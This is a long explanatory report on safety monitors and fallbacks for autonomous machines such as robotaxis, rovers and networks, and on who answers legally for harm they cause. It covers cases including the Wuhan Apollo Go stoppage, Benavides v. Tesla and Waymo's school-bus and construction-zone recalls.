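On one machine, a motorised arm kept a pole balanced upright. The researchers estimated the positions and speeds from which a simple controller could recover the pole, and scored them from 0 (balanced) to 1 (the edge of the recoverable region). Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculated the score and checked that the network was still sending fresh commands. When a strong push caused the network to start losing control of the pole, the monitor switched to the simple controller. It returned control to the network only once the score fell below 0.1. Without the gap between this threshold and the higher one for switching to the simple controller, control might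 have flipped rapidly back and forth.

As the warehouse example shows, a monitor should predict the next state, but the pole's monitor used only the current one. The researchers left out the prediction because the computer had little time to spare and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They never saw this cause trouble, but they advise other designers to consider the issue.

The other machine was a rover with a top speed of about 3 metres a second, which drove a 20-metre course through corridors. As obstacles came closer, the monitor limited the rover to 1.5 and then 1 metre a second, and finally stopped it. A person then had to confirm that the network could resume. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres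 a second. The rover swayed towards the walls, but the monitor slowed it and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

The test is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism would fail, because the researchers describe individual runs and don't report a collision rate. They also kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small, because larger zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide.

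### What a checker can verify

The rover's monitor relied on distance and speed, which sensors can measure directly. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, explain how an earlier design called Perception Simplex does this for cars. Its checker uses lidar and a conventional algorithm that is certain to detect an obstacle if

height ≥ *k* × distance + *b*

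where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the checker would be certain to detect an obstacle 0.3 metres high from 20 metres away, and one 0.5 metres high from 40 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 20 metres from about 46 km/h and within 40 metres from about 69 km/h. Engineers can therefore work out a safe top speed from the smallest obstacle they need to avoid.

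This checker detects obstacles without identifying them, which is often sufficient. Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its classification of the woman crossing the road, but a checker of this kind would not have needed to classify her. It would not have helped in Austin, where the Waymo car had to detect whether a school bus had its signals on. A monitor that could check this would have to recognise buses, lights and stop arms itself, and might be as hard to verify as the software it was checking.

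Restricting where a system operates can sometimes make up for this. Waymo could keep its cars off a street at the times when school buses stop there, which requires only a map, a timetable and a clock. Waymo would lose some trips, and the restriction would fail if a bus ran late.

Perception Simplex can intervene only by ordering a full stop, so it may stop a car that could have steered around the obstacle. In the newer design, the checker first reports which limit the driving software's plan would break, and the software produces another plan. The checker overrides the software only if that plan also breaks a limit. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always meets the safety limits if a safe action is always available. The proof doesn't cover hazards that the limits leave out. For example, a full stop can satisfy a rule about obstacles ahead and still leave the car in the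 path of a lorry behind.

### What independence is worth

Two monitors are independent if, when one misses a fault, the other is no more likely to miss it. If two independent monitors each miss one fault in 1,000, they would both miss only one fault in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

If two monitors each miss one fault in 1,000, and 5% of those misses share a cause, both will miss about one fault in 20,000 (5% of 1/1,000). Such common cause failures make the pair about 50 times worse than if their misses were independent. Halving each monitor's misses would reduce the rate to about one in 40,000, while cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would reduce it to about one in 91,000. A third monitor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

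The usual shared causes are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the monitors themselves.

| Shared cause | Example | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One dirty lidar misleads both the driving software and its checker | Give the checker its own sensor, preferably of another type |
| Data | Both programs use a map that omits a new barrier | Check the map against what the sensors detect |
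| Supplier | Two products contain the same faulty component | Ask suppliers what their software contains |
| Network | Facebook's engineers lost their repair tools along with the network | Keep a separate connection for repairs, and test it |
| Power | One power cut stops a server and its backup | Use separate supplies |

The rover had some of these weaknesses. Its network and its monitor used the same lidar and ran on the same chip. Software barriers kept a fault in the network from corrupting the monitor, but a loss of power would have stopped both.

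Experts differ on how important it is for the two programs to have different designs. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault present in every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's 2001 paper, which warns that splitting a development budget between several versions can make a system less reliable. Sha thought a simple, reliable core mattered more than how much the versions differed. The two views are fairly compatible, since a simple checker will usually differ from the complex software anyway. Neither approach protects against a mistake in the specification that both teams followed.

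Engineers can check whether two monitors are independent by tracing each one's sensors, power and connections back to their sources, and disconnecting these one at a time to see what else stops. This is more practical than waiting for failures, which can rarely prove independence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one fault in a million gets past both monitors, engineers would need to observe about three million faults without both monitors missing the same one.

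### The Wuhan stoppage

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stalled robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of Chinese internet company Baidu. The police blamed a suspected "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stalled, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

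*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated section of a ring road, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and didn't have to stop in the lane.

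Other passengers got help sooner. One waited ten minutes, pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presents the lost connection as fact but gives no source. A lost connection fits the recorded message, though a "network issue" could mean a failed mobile link, a crashed server or something else. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* says Wuhan had more than 1,000 of these cars. It would help to know how many were on the road that evening, because a fault that stopped all of them would point to a different cause from one that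 stopped only some.

A city transport official said on 2 April that the findings would become public. By July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not explained the cause or its repairs.

In April, Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter more cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that an industry-wide safety review ended in late June and that some cities then gradually began issuing permits again. By August, Baidu's cars were taking passengers in some outer districts of Wuhan.

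The authorities ended the freeze without a public account of what had failed. They may well know the cause, but unless they have shared it privately, other companies can't check whether their own fleets have the same fault.

### What "safe" means for each machine

If the cars in Wuhan did lose contact with the servers, the designers may have intended them to stop. Stopping prevents a car from hitting something ahead, but traffic behind may then hit it. For example, a driver doing 80 km/h on an elevated road might see a stationary car only 50 metres ahead when the van in front changes lanes. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, the driver would need about 75 metres to stop, and would hit the car at about 60 km/h.

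| Machine | Simplest fallback | How it can cause harm | Better fallback | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on an elevated road | Stop in the lane | Traffic hits it from behind, and passengers can't safely get out | Drive slowly to an exit or shoulder | Steering, obstacle detection, a stored map |
| Ship under way | Stop the engine | It drifts and loses most of its steering | Avoid other vessels until it reaches a waiting area | Engine, steering, radar, navigation software |
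| Robot beside a worker | Stop and lock the wheels | It may keep a trapped worker pinned | Stop, then let staff release the brakes and push it away | A brake release that staff can reach |
| Network | Shut down | Everything that depends on it stops | Keep carrying traffic on the last good configuration and block new changes | A stored copy that machines can read without the control plane |

The better fallback nearly always needs more working equipment. A car needs only its brakes to stop in its lane, but to reach an exit it must also steer, detect obstacles and determine its position. This complicates Simplex, whose reliability comes from having a simple backup. The sensible compromise is to have several fallbacks in order of preference. A car that has lost only its connection should drive to an exit, one with a damaged sensor might pull onto the nearest shoulder, and one that can no longer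 detect obstacles should stop where it is. A ship that has lost its link to shore can keep navigating if its own radar and software work.

Restoring the last good configuration can cause problems of its own, because the network may have changed since it was saved. If engineers have removed a server, the old settings may send traffic to a machine that no longer exists. They can also reopen a security flaw that a later change had fixed.

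A fallback that is safe for one machine may also be unsafe when many machines use it at once. A fleet of cars that stalls all at once can block the routes its own repair crews need, whereas a single stalled car causes a queue. After the San Francisco power cut, Gioino reports, the head of the city's emergency department complained that responders were having to move Waymo's cars and were becoming "a default roadside assistance".

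According to the 凤凰网 column, China's June 2026 draft of a mandatory standard requires a car to use its own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. This would rule out a design that relies on a remote helper to get the car out of traffic.

### The joint guidance on AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) covers adding AI to operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, an American cyber agency, led the work and published it in December 2025 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is for organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as water treatment works, but much of it would suit a port or a robot warehouse.

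The guidance asks these organisations to:

- set thresholds at which a process stops using AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control;
- record a "known good state", so that staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails, and add this to their emergency procedures.

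It also warns that AI acting directly on equipment can let a problem escalate before anyone notices. This is a good reason to use automatic thresholds, and it weakens the advice to rely on a person, who must meet the same time condition as any other monitor.

Manual control is a realistic fallback only if staff keep their skills, and the agencies recognise that staff who rely on AI may lose them. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its fallback has to be automatic at least until somebody reaches it.

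The guidance is voluntary and doesn't say where to set the thresholds. That is reasonable for advice covering so many industries, but an organisation could follow it on paper by setting a threshold so lax that the AI never reaches it. An inspector would learn more by asking when the fallback last took over and what happened.

### Testing a fallback before it is needed

A backup can fail long before anyone needs it, and nobody will notice unless someone tests it. If a backup develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and engineers test it once a year and repair any fault they find, it will be out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

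CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production. Engineers can test Sha's three properties at each stage. To test protection, they can make the main software send absurd commands, as Nesti and colleagues did with their simulated attack. To test timing, they can overload the computer and measure how quickly the backup responds. To test fault tolerance, they can disconnect a sensor, the power or the data link while the machine is moving.

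A few successful trials are weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. If it works in all of 60 realistic trials, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Most of these would have to be simulated, with enough physical trials to check that the simulation is accurate.

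The trials should also include everything failing at once, which Facebook's drills had left out. A robotaxi company could run a realistic drill by cutting the connection to 100 cars on a closed course with bridges and narrow lanes while volunteers inside press the SOS buttons. It could then count how many cars left the traffic lanes and measure how long each passenger waited for an answer. Such a drill would have been useful in Wuhan whatever caused the stoppage, because where the cars stopped and the slow replies put passengers at risk.

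## Who answers for harm

The police reported no injuries when Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, so afterwards the public mainly lacked an explanation. If a passenger had died, the family might also have wanted compensation, and prosecutors might have looked for evidence of a crime.

People and companies can answer for harm in several ways. They are morally responsible if others can fairly blame them. They are criminally guilty if a court finds that they committed a crime, and liable in civil law if they have to pay for the harm, whether or not they were at fault. They may also have a duty to explain what happened, even if nobody did anything wrong. One of these does not imply the others. For example, a court can convict a driver who has no money to pay the victim, and an insurer pays for crashes it did not cause.

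### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is morally responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, set out the argument in 2004. It goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave. Someone who uses it as specified takes over control, and responsibility with it. If the machine behaves differently, the maker is responsible.
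3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.

A candle illustrates the second premise. If it burns down the house in normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is. A lift that learns from traffic in its building fits neither case. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but the lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Matthias adds that society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

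The third premise is less true of a robotaxi than of the lift. Developers usually train driving software before they install it, and they can test the version they release. But they can't predict everything it will do in traffic, so a weaker version of the premise holds.

The first premise is more doubtful, because the argument works only if it means that people must be able to predict the particular act. A drunk driver can't predict which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, and we blame him anyway. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee against a particular error and so don't help to decide who is responsible. But suppose a company knows that its cars injure someone about once every two million miles. If it chooses to drive them 20 million miles, it can expect about ten injuries, even though it can't predict who will be hurt.

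Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly reply, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, that if a car company's manager puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, we can fairly blame the manager for the result. They are less sure about blaming the engineers, who have less power over that decision.

This reply doesn't close the gap completely, because accepting a risk is not always wrong. A bridge can collapse even when everyone involved took reasonable care. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller conclude that society can accept some harm that nobody is to blame for, if the risk is as low as technically feasible and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide how much risk is tolerable, and that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. The objection is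 fair, but a regulator could answer much of it by setting the standard in public.

### Several gaps and their remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the responsibility gap consists of at least four problems. The table applies their categories to cases like those in earlier sections and gives a possible remedy for each.

| Gap | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody is fairly to blame | Several small, excusable mistakes combine to cause a crash | Clear duties for each party before the system goes into use |
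| Moral accountability: people can't explain their actions to each other | An engineer approves a repair because an AI agent recommended it and can't say why it was right | Better information, and time to understand it |
| Public accountability: citizens get no explanation from public bodies | Chinese authorities lift a freeze on robotaxi permits without saying what failed | Published investigations |
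| Active responsibility: people don't see preventing harm as their job | Programmers know a system's limits but leave safety to its users | Training, and the authority to delay a release |

Compensation does little for most of these. A rich company may find it easier to pay victims than to change how it works, and it can pay them without explaining anything. Making software's decisions explainable isn't enough either, because engineers may need to study a decision for weeks before they understand it.

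### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people blame the nearest human operator, even though that person had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control. The aircraft stalled, and a pilot raised its nose when he should have lowered it. Its angle became so extreme at one point that the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused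 on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had known that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

Elish argues that certification encourages this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. But the public didn't hear about it until months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish studied public perceptions of blame and chose her cases to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how common the problem is or how often courts also misplace the blame.

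### The prosecution after Tempe

Elish discussed the Uber test driver in Tempe while prosecutors were still considering charges. Within days of the crash in March 2018, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Uber settled with members of the victim's family soon after the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

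The driver doesn't fit the control part of Elish's definition, because she had a working brake and would have had time to use it if she had not been looking at her phone. Prosecutors might well have charged someone who killed a pedestrian in an ordinary car while looking at a phone.

The idea better describes how the blame was divided. Uber had removed other safeguards, such as Volvo's automatic braking, but only the driver was convicted. This may be because of what prosecutors have to prove, rather than because the public was unfair to her. They must prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, and it is easier to show that one person looked away from the road than that a company's many decisions amounted to a crime.

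A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. If a child had died, this would be a clearer case of a person being blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. The assistant had no brake and perhaps no clear view, but the log would show their one-word answer just before the car moved. Similarly, the master of an uncrewed ship stays responsible for it when the data link fails, even though the master then has no way to stop it.

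### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, as one did after a fatal crash in Florida. The facts come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, engaged. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. It hit the SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

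The case against McGee was strong. He accepted that driving safely was his job, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, and the car let him use it on a two-lane rural road. He also had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of it.

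Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom replied that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims, but let a jury decide whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. One alleged design defect was that drivers could turn Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

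In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. The compensatory sums are Tesla's share of about $129 million in losses found by the jury. McGee, who was responsible for the rest, had already settled. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

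Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. No decision had emerged by early December.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which relays an Electrek report. If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of compensatory damages, it would be about $128 million, cutting the total to roughly $170 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, and the $200 million in punitive damages would stand.

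Business groups say the verdict could stifle innovation, while an association of plaintiffs' lawyers says liability encourages safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, and one verdict is poor evidence for either. The precaution at issue was fairly modest, since the car already had a map and a record of the strikeouts.

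The jury held both the user and the maker responsible for the same crash. This weakens the idea that only one of them can be responsible, with responsibility passing from one to the other as Matthias describes. The verdict also shows that the operator does not always take all the blame, though the jury assigned McGee two-thirds of it.

### British, German and Californian rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving away from the person in the car. Before the government authorises a car to drive itself, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how the car drives. If the car may need a person to take over, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, this person cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity ends if they fail to take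 over after a proper request, and it doesn't cover duties such as insuring the car. The immunity would not have helped McGee, because the Act allows the government to authorise only systems that can drive safely without a person watching.

If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys. The regulator can fine the authorised company or the operator, and can suspend its permission. Giving the regulator false safety information is a crime, and a more serious one if it leads to a death.

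Most of this is not yet in use. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026, but kept the second half of 2027 as its target for the full scheme.

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless car. This person can switch off the driving system remotely and approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it can't continue without breaking traffic rules. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

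In California, traffic tickets go to drivers, so police officers who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine by itself, but the DMV can restrict the permit of a company that collects many of them.

| | Britain | Germany | California |
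|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for bad driving | Authorised company or licensed operator | Owner, manufacturer and technical supervisor, each for their own duties | Manufacturer |
| Who pays an injured person | Insurer, without proof of fault | Owner or its insurer, without proof of fault | Whoever a court finds liable, usually for negligence or a defective product |
| Status | Full scheme due in the second half of 2027 | In force since 2021 | Notices since July 2026 |

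### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A bus sold in 2025 is still covered by the 1985 directive. Under both directives, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the cause was an update, or the lack of a security update, within the manufacturer's control. This ties liability to the power to change the software, which a manufacturer may keep for years after the sale.

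The directive also gives a practical answer to Matthias. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. Under the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The injured person can then be compensated without settling whether the manufacturer is morally to blame. Part of the gap may reopen, however, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may still hold manufacturers liable in some of these cases.

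Injured people would struggle to prove a defect in software they can't inspect, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence if they present a plausible claim. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

### One wrong answer under two laws

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody in the front seats stops at roadworks. It sends a remote assistant a blurred picture of a worker's sign to check whether the sign shows "stop" or "go". The assistant answers "go", and the car drives on and hits a cyclist, who has losses of 400,000, in pounds or euros. A court finds the cyclist 10% at fault for riding without lights.

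In Britain, once the new scheme is running, the car's insurer would pay the £360,000. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer liable when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The assistant's answer probably wouldn't change this, because she wasn't controlling the car's motion or watching it so that she could intervene immediately. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the operator, as her employer, or from the developer, if the software should have rejected her answer. The regulator could act against either company. The assistant probably would not have committed a driving offence.

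In Germany, the car's owner, probably the robotaxi company, would be liable for the €360,000 even if it was not at fault, and its insurer would pay. The law limits such claims to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident, far more than the cyclist needs. The assistant would be personally liable only if she had been careless. The owner's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor.

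The cyclist therefore gets the same sum in both countries, without having to find out why the assistant was wrong. The assistant is in a worse position in Germany, where the technical supervisor is an individual with legal duties and criminal law doesn't apply to companies. If prosecutors thought a crime had occurred, they could charge her or a manager. She could become a moral crumple zone even though the insurance protects her from having to pay the compensation.

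The assistant would have a good defence if the picture was too blurred to judge and her screen gave her no way to report that. Because the car has a duty to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, its software would also be scrutinised. Under the new directive, the cyclist could sue the manufacturer, arguing that the car should have detected her and stopped, whatever the assistant said.

### Why outages leave people out of pocket

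People affected by a network outage mostly lose time or money, and liability rules help them much less than they help the cyclist. The new Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a shop's lost sales.

A cloud customer has to rely on its contract. AWS's standard customer agreement excludes liability for lost profits and revenue, and limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months. The usual remedy is a credit against future bills.

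Suppose a retailer pays $20,000 a month for a cloud service, and its contract gives a 30% credit if the service is available for less than 99% of the month. A 14.5-hour outage, the length of the AWS outage in October 2025, would reduce availability in a 31-day month to about 98%, so the retailer would get a $6,000 credit. If it lost $500,000 in profit because its robots stood still, the credit would cover 1.2% of the loss. Proving that the cloud company was careless might not help, because the contract also excludes liability for lost profit.

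The retailer's customers have no contract with the cloud company, and courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. In the English case Spartan Steel v Martin (1972), workmen cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on four more batches that the outage stopped it from making. The court feared that allowing such claims could let a whole district sue over one cut cable.

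That worry is greater for a cloud company, since one fault can affect millions of people. Limits on liability also keep prices down, because a company that had to insure every customer's profits would charge for it. But these limits weaken the incentive to prevent outages. If an outage costs customers $1 billion and the company gives them $20 million in credits, it bears 2% of their loss, plus the damage to its own reputation.

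Large customers can sometimes get around a contract's limit on liability by proving gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness, but a small shop could rarely afford such a case. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights. Delta sued for about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million, but in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let the gross negligence claim go ahead.

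The retailer's contract with the cloud company matters less to an employee injured when an outage disconnects a robot, because she hasn't agreed to it. She could claim against the robot's manufacturer, which under the EU's Machinery Regulation must ensure that a lost connection doesn't create a danger. If the manufacturer then tried to recover the money from its own cloud company, it could face the same limit as the retailer.

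## What public authorities can see and stop

Liability rules mostly apply after someone has been harmed. A public authority can act earlier if it monitors the operator much as a safety driver monitors a car. It then has to meet the same four conditions as any other monitor, from observing the problem to acting in time.

### What reaches the regulator

In the United States, the maker of a driverless car certifies that the car meets federal standards. NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, does not approve the car before it goes on the road, but looks for defects afterwards.

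| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | When, where and how badly a car crashed | Dangerous driving that ends without a crash |
| Stored vehicle data | What the software detected and did | Trips the regulator doesn't know to ask about |
| Complaints and video | Behaviour that alarmed riders, police or schools | How often it happens when nobody is filming |
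| Audits | Whether a company follows its procedures | Whether the procedures work on the street |

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 feature was on during the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills somebody or in which the car hits a pedestrian. They must report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

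NHTSA can also demand information, open an investigation and order a recall, though companies usually start recalls themselves. Robotaxi companies need permits in California, which NHTSA does not issue. The state's DMV can restrict or withdraw them, but it has no authority in other states.

### The school bus repair

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on, as if it were in the way, while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, which its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates to 22 September, about a week after the software had reached most of the fleet.

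Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo owns all the cars and had already fixed them, so this kind of software recall is mainly a public record that a defect existed.

None of these cases involved a collision, so NHTSA's crash reports would not have revealed them. The Austin school district counted 19 passes and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company would comply. Waymo declined because it believed the repair was sufficient. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the district had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars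 may still have had the old software, since the installation took until 17 November.

The fault repaired in November can't explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating. In the first, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. The repair changed the software's priorities and could not have prevented that mistake. Different faults can cause the same violation, so it can recur even after a company properly repairs one of them.

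Chen reported that NHTSA opened a "recall query" on 6 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging but does not rule out further incidents, because schools were on summer holiday for part of that time and a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

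Waymo finished repairing its fleet 56 days after the first known incident. NHTSA began its formal check of the repair 354 days later.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

The freeway recall was similar, but the cars returned to the same roads sooner. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents on three days. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either not recognised the zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

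Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on a recall on 8 June, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. By 29 June it had updated every affected car. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

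NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, described the remedy as still under development on 17 June, though Waymo had begun installing it the day before. In the letter, NHTSA asks for eight quarterly reports and three annual ones. Such reports mostly track how many vehicles have been repaired, which is useful when owners ignore recall notices. Waymo had repaired all the recalled vehicles before the first report was due, so the remaining question was whether the repair worked.

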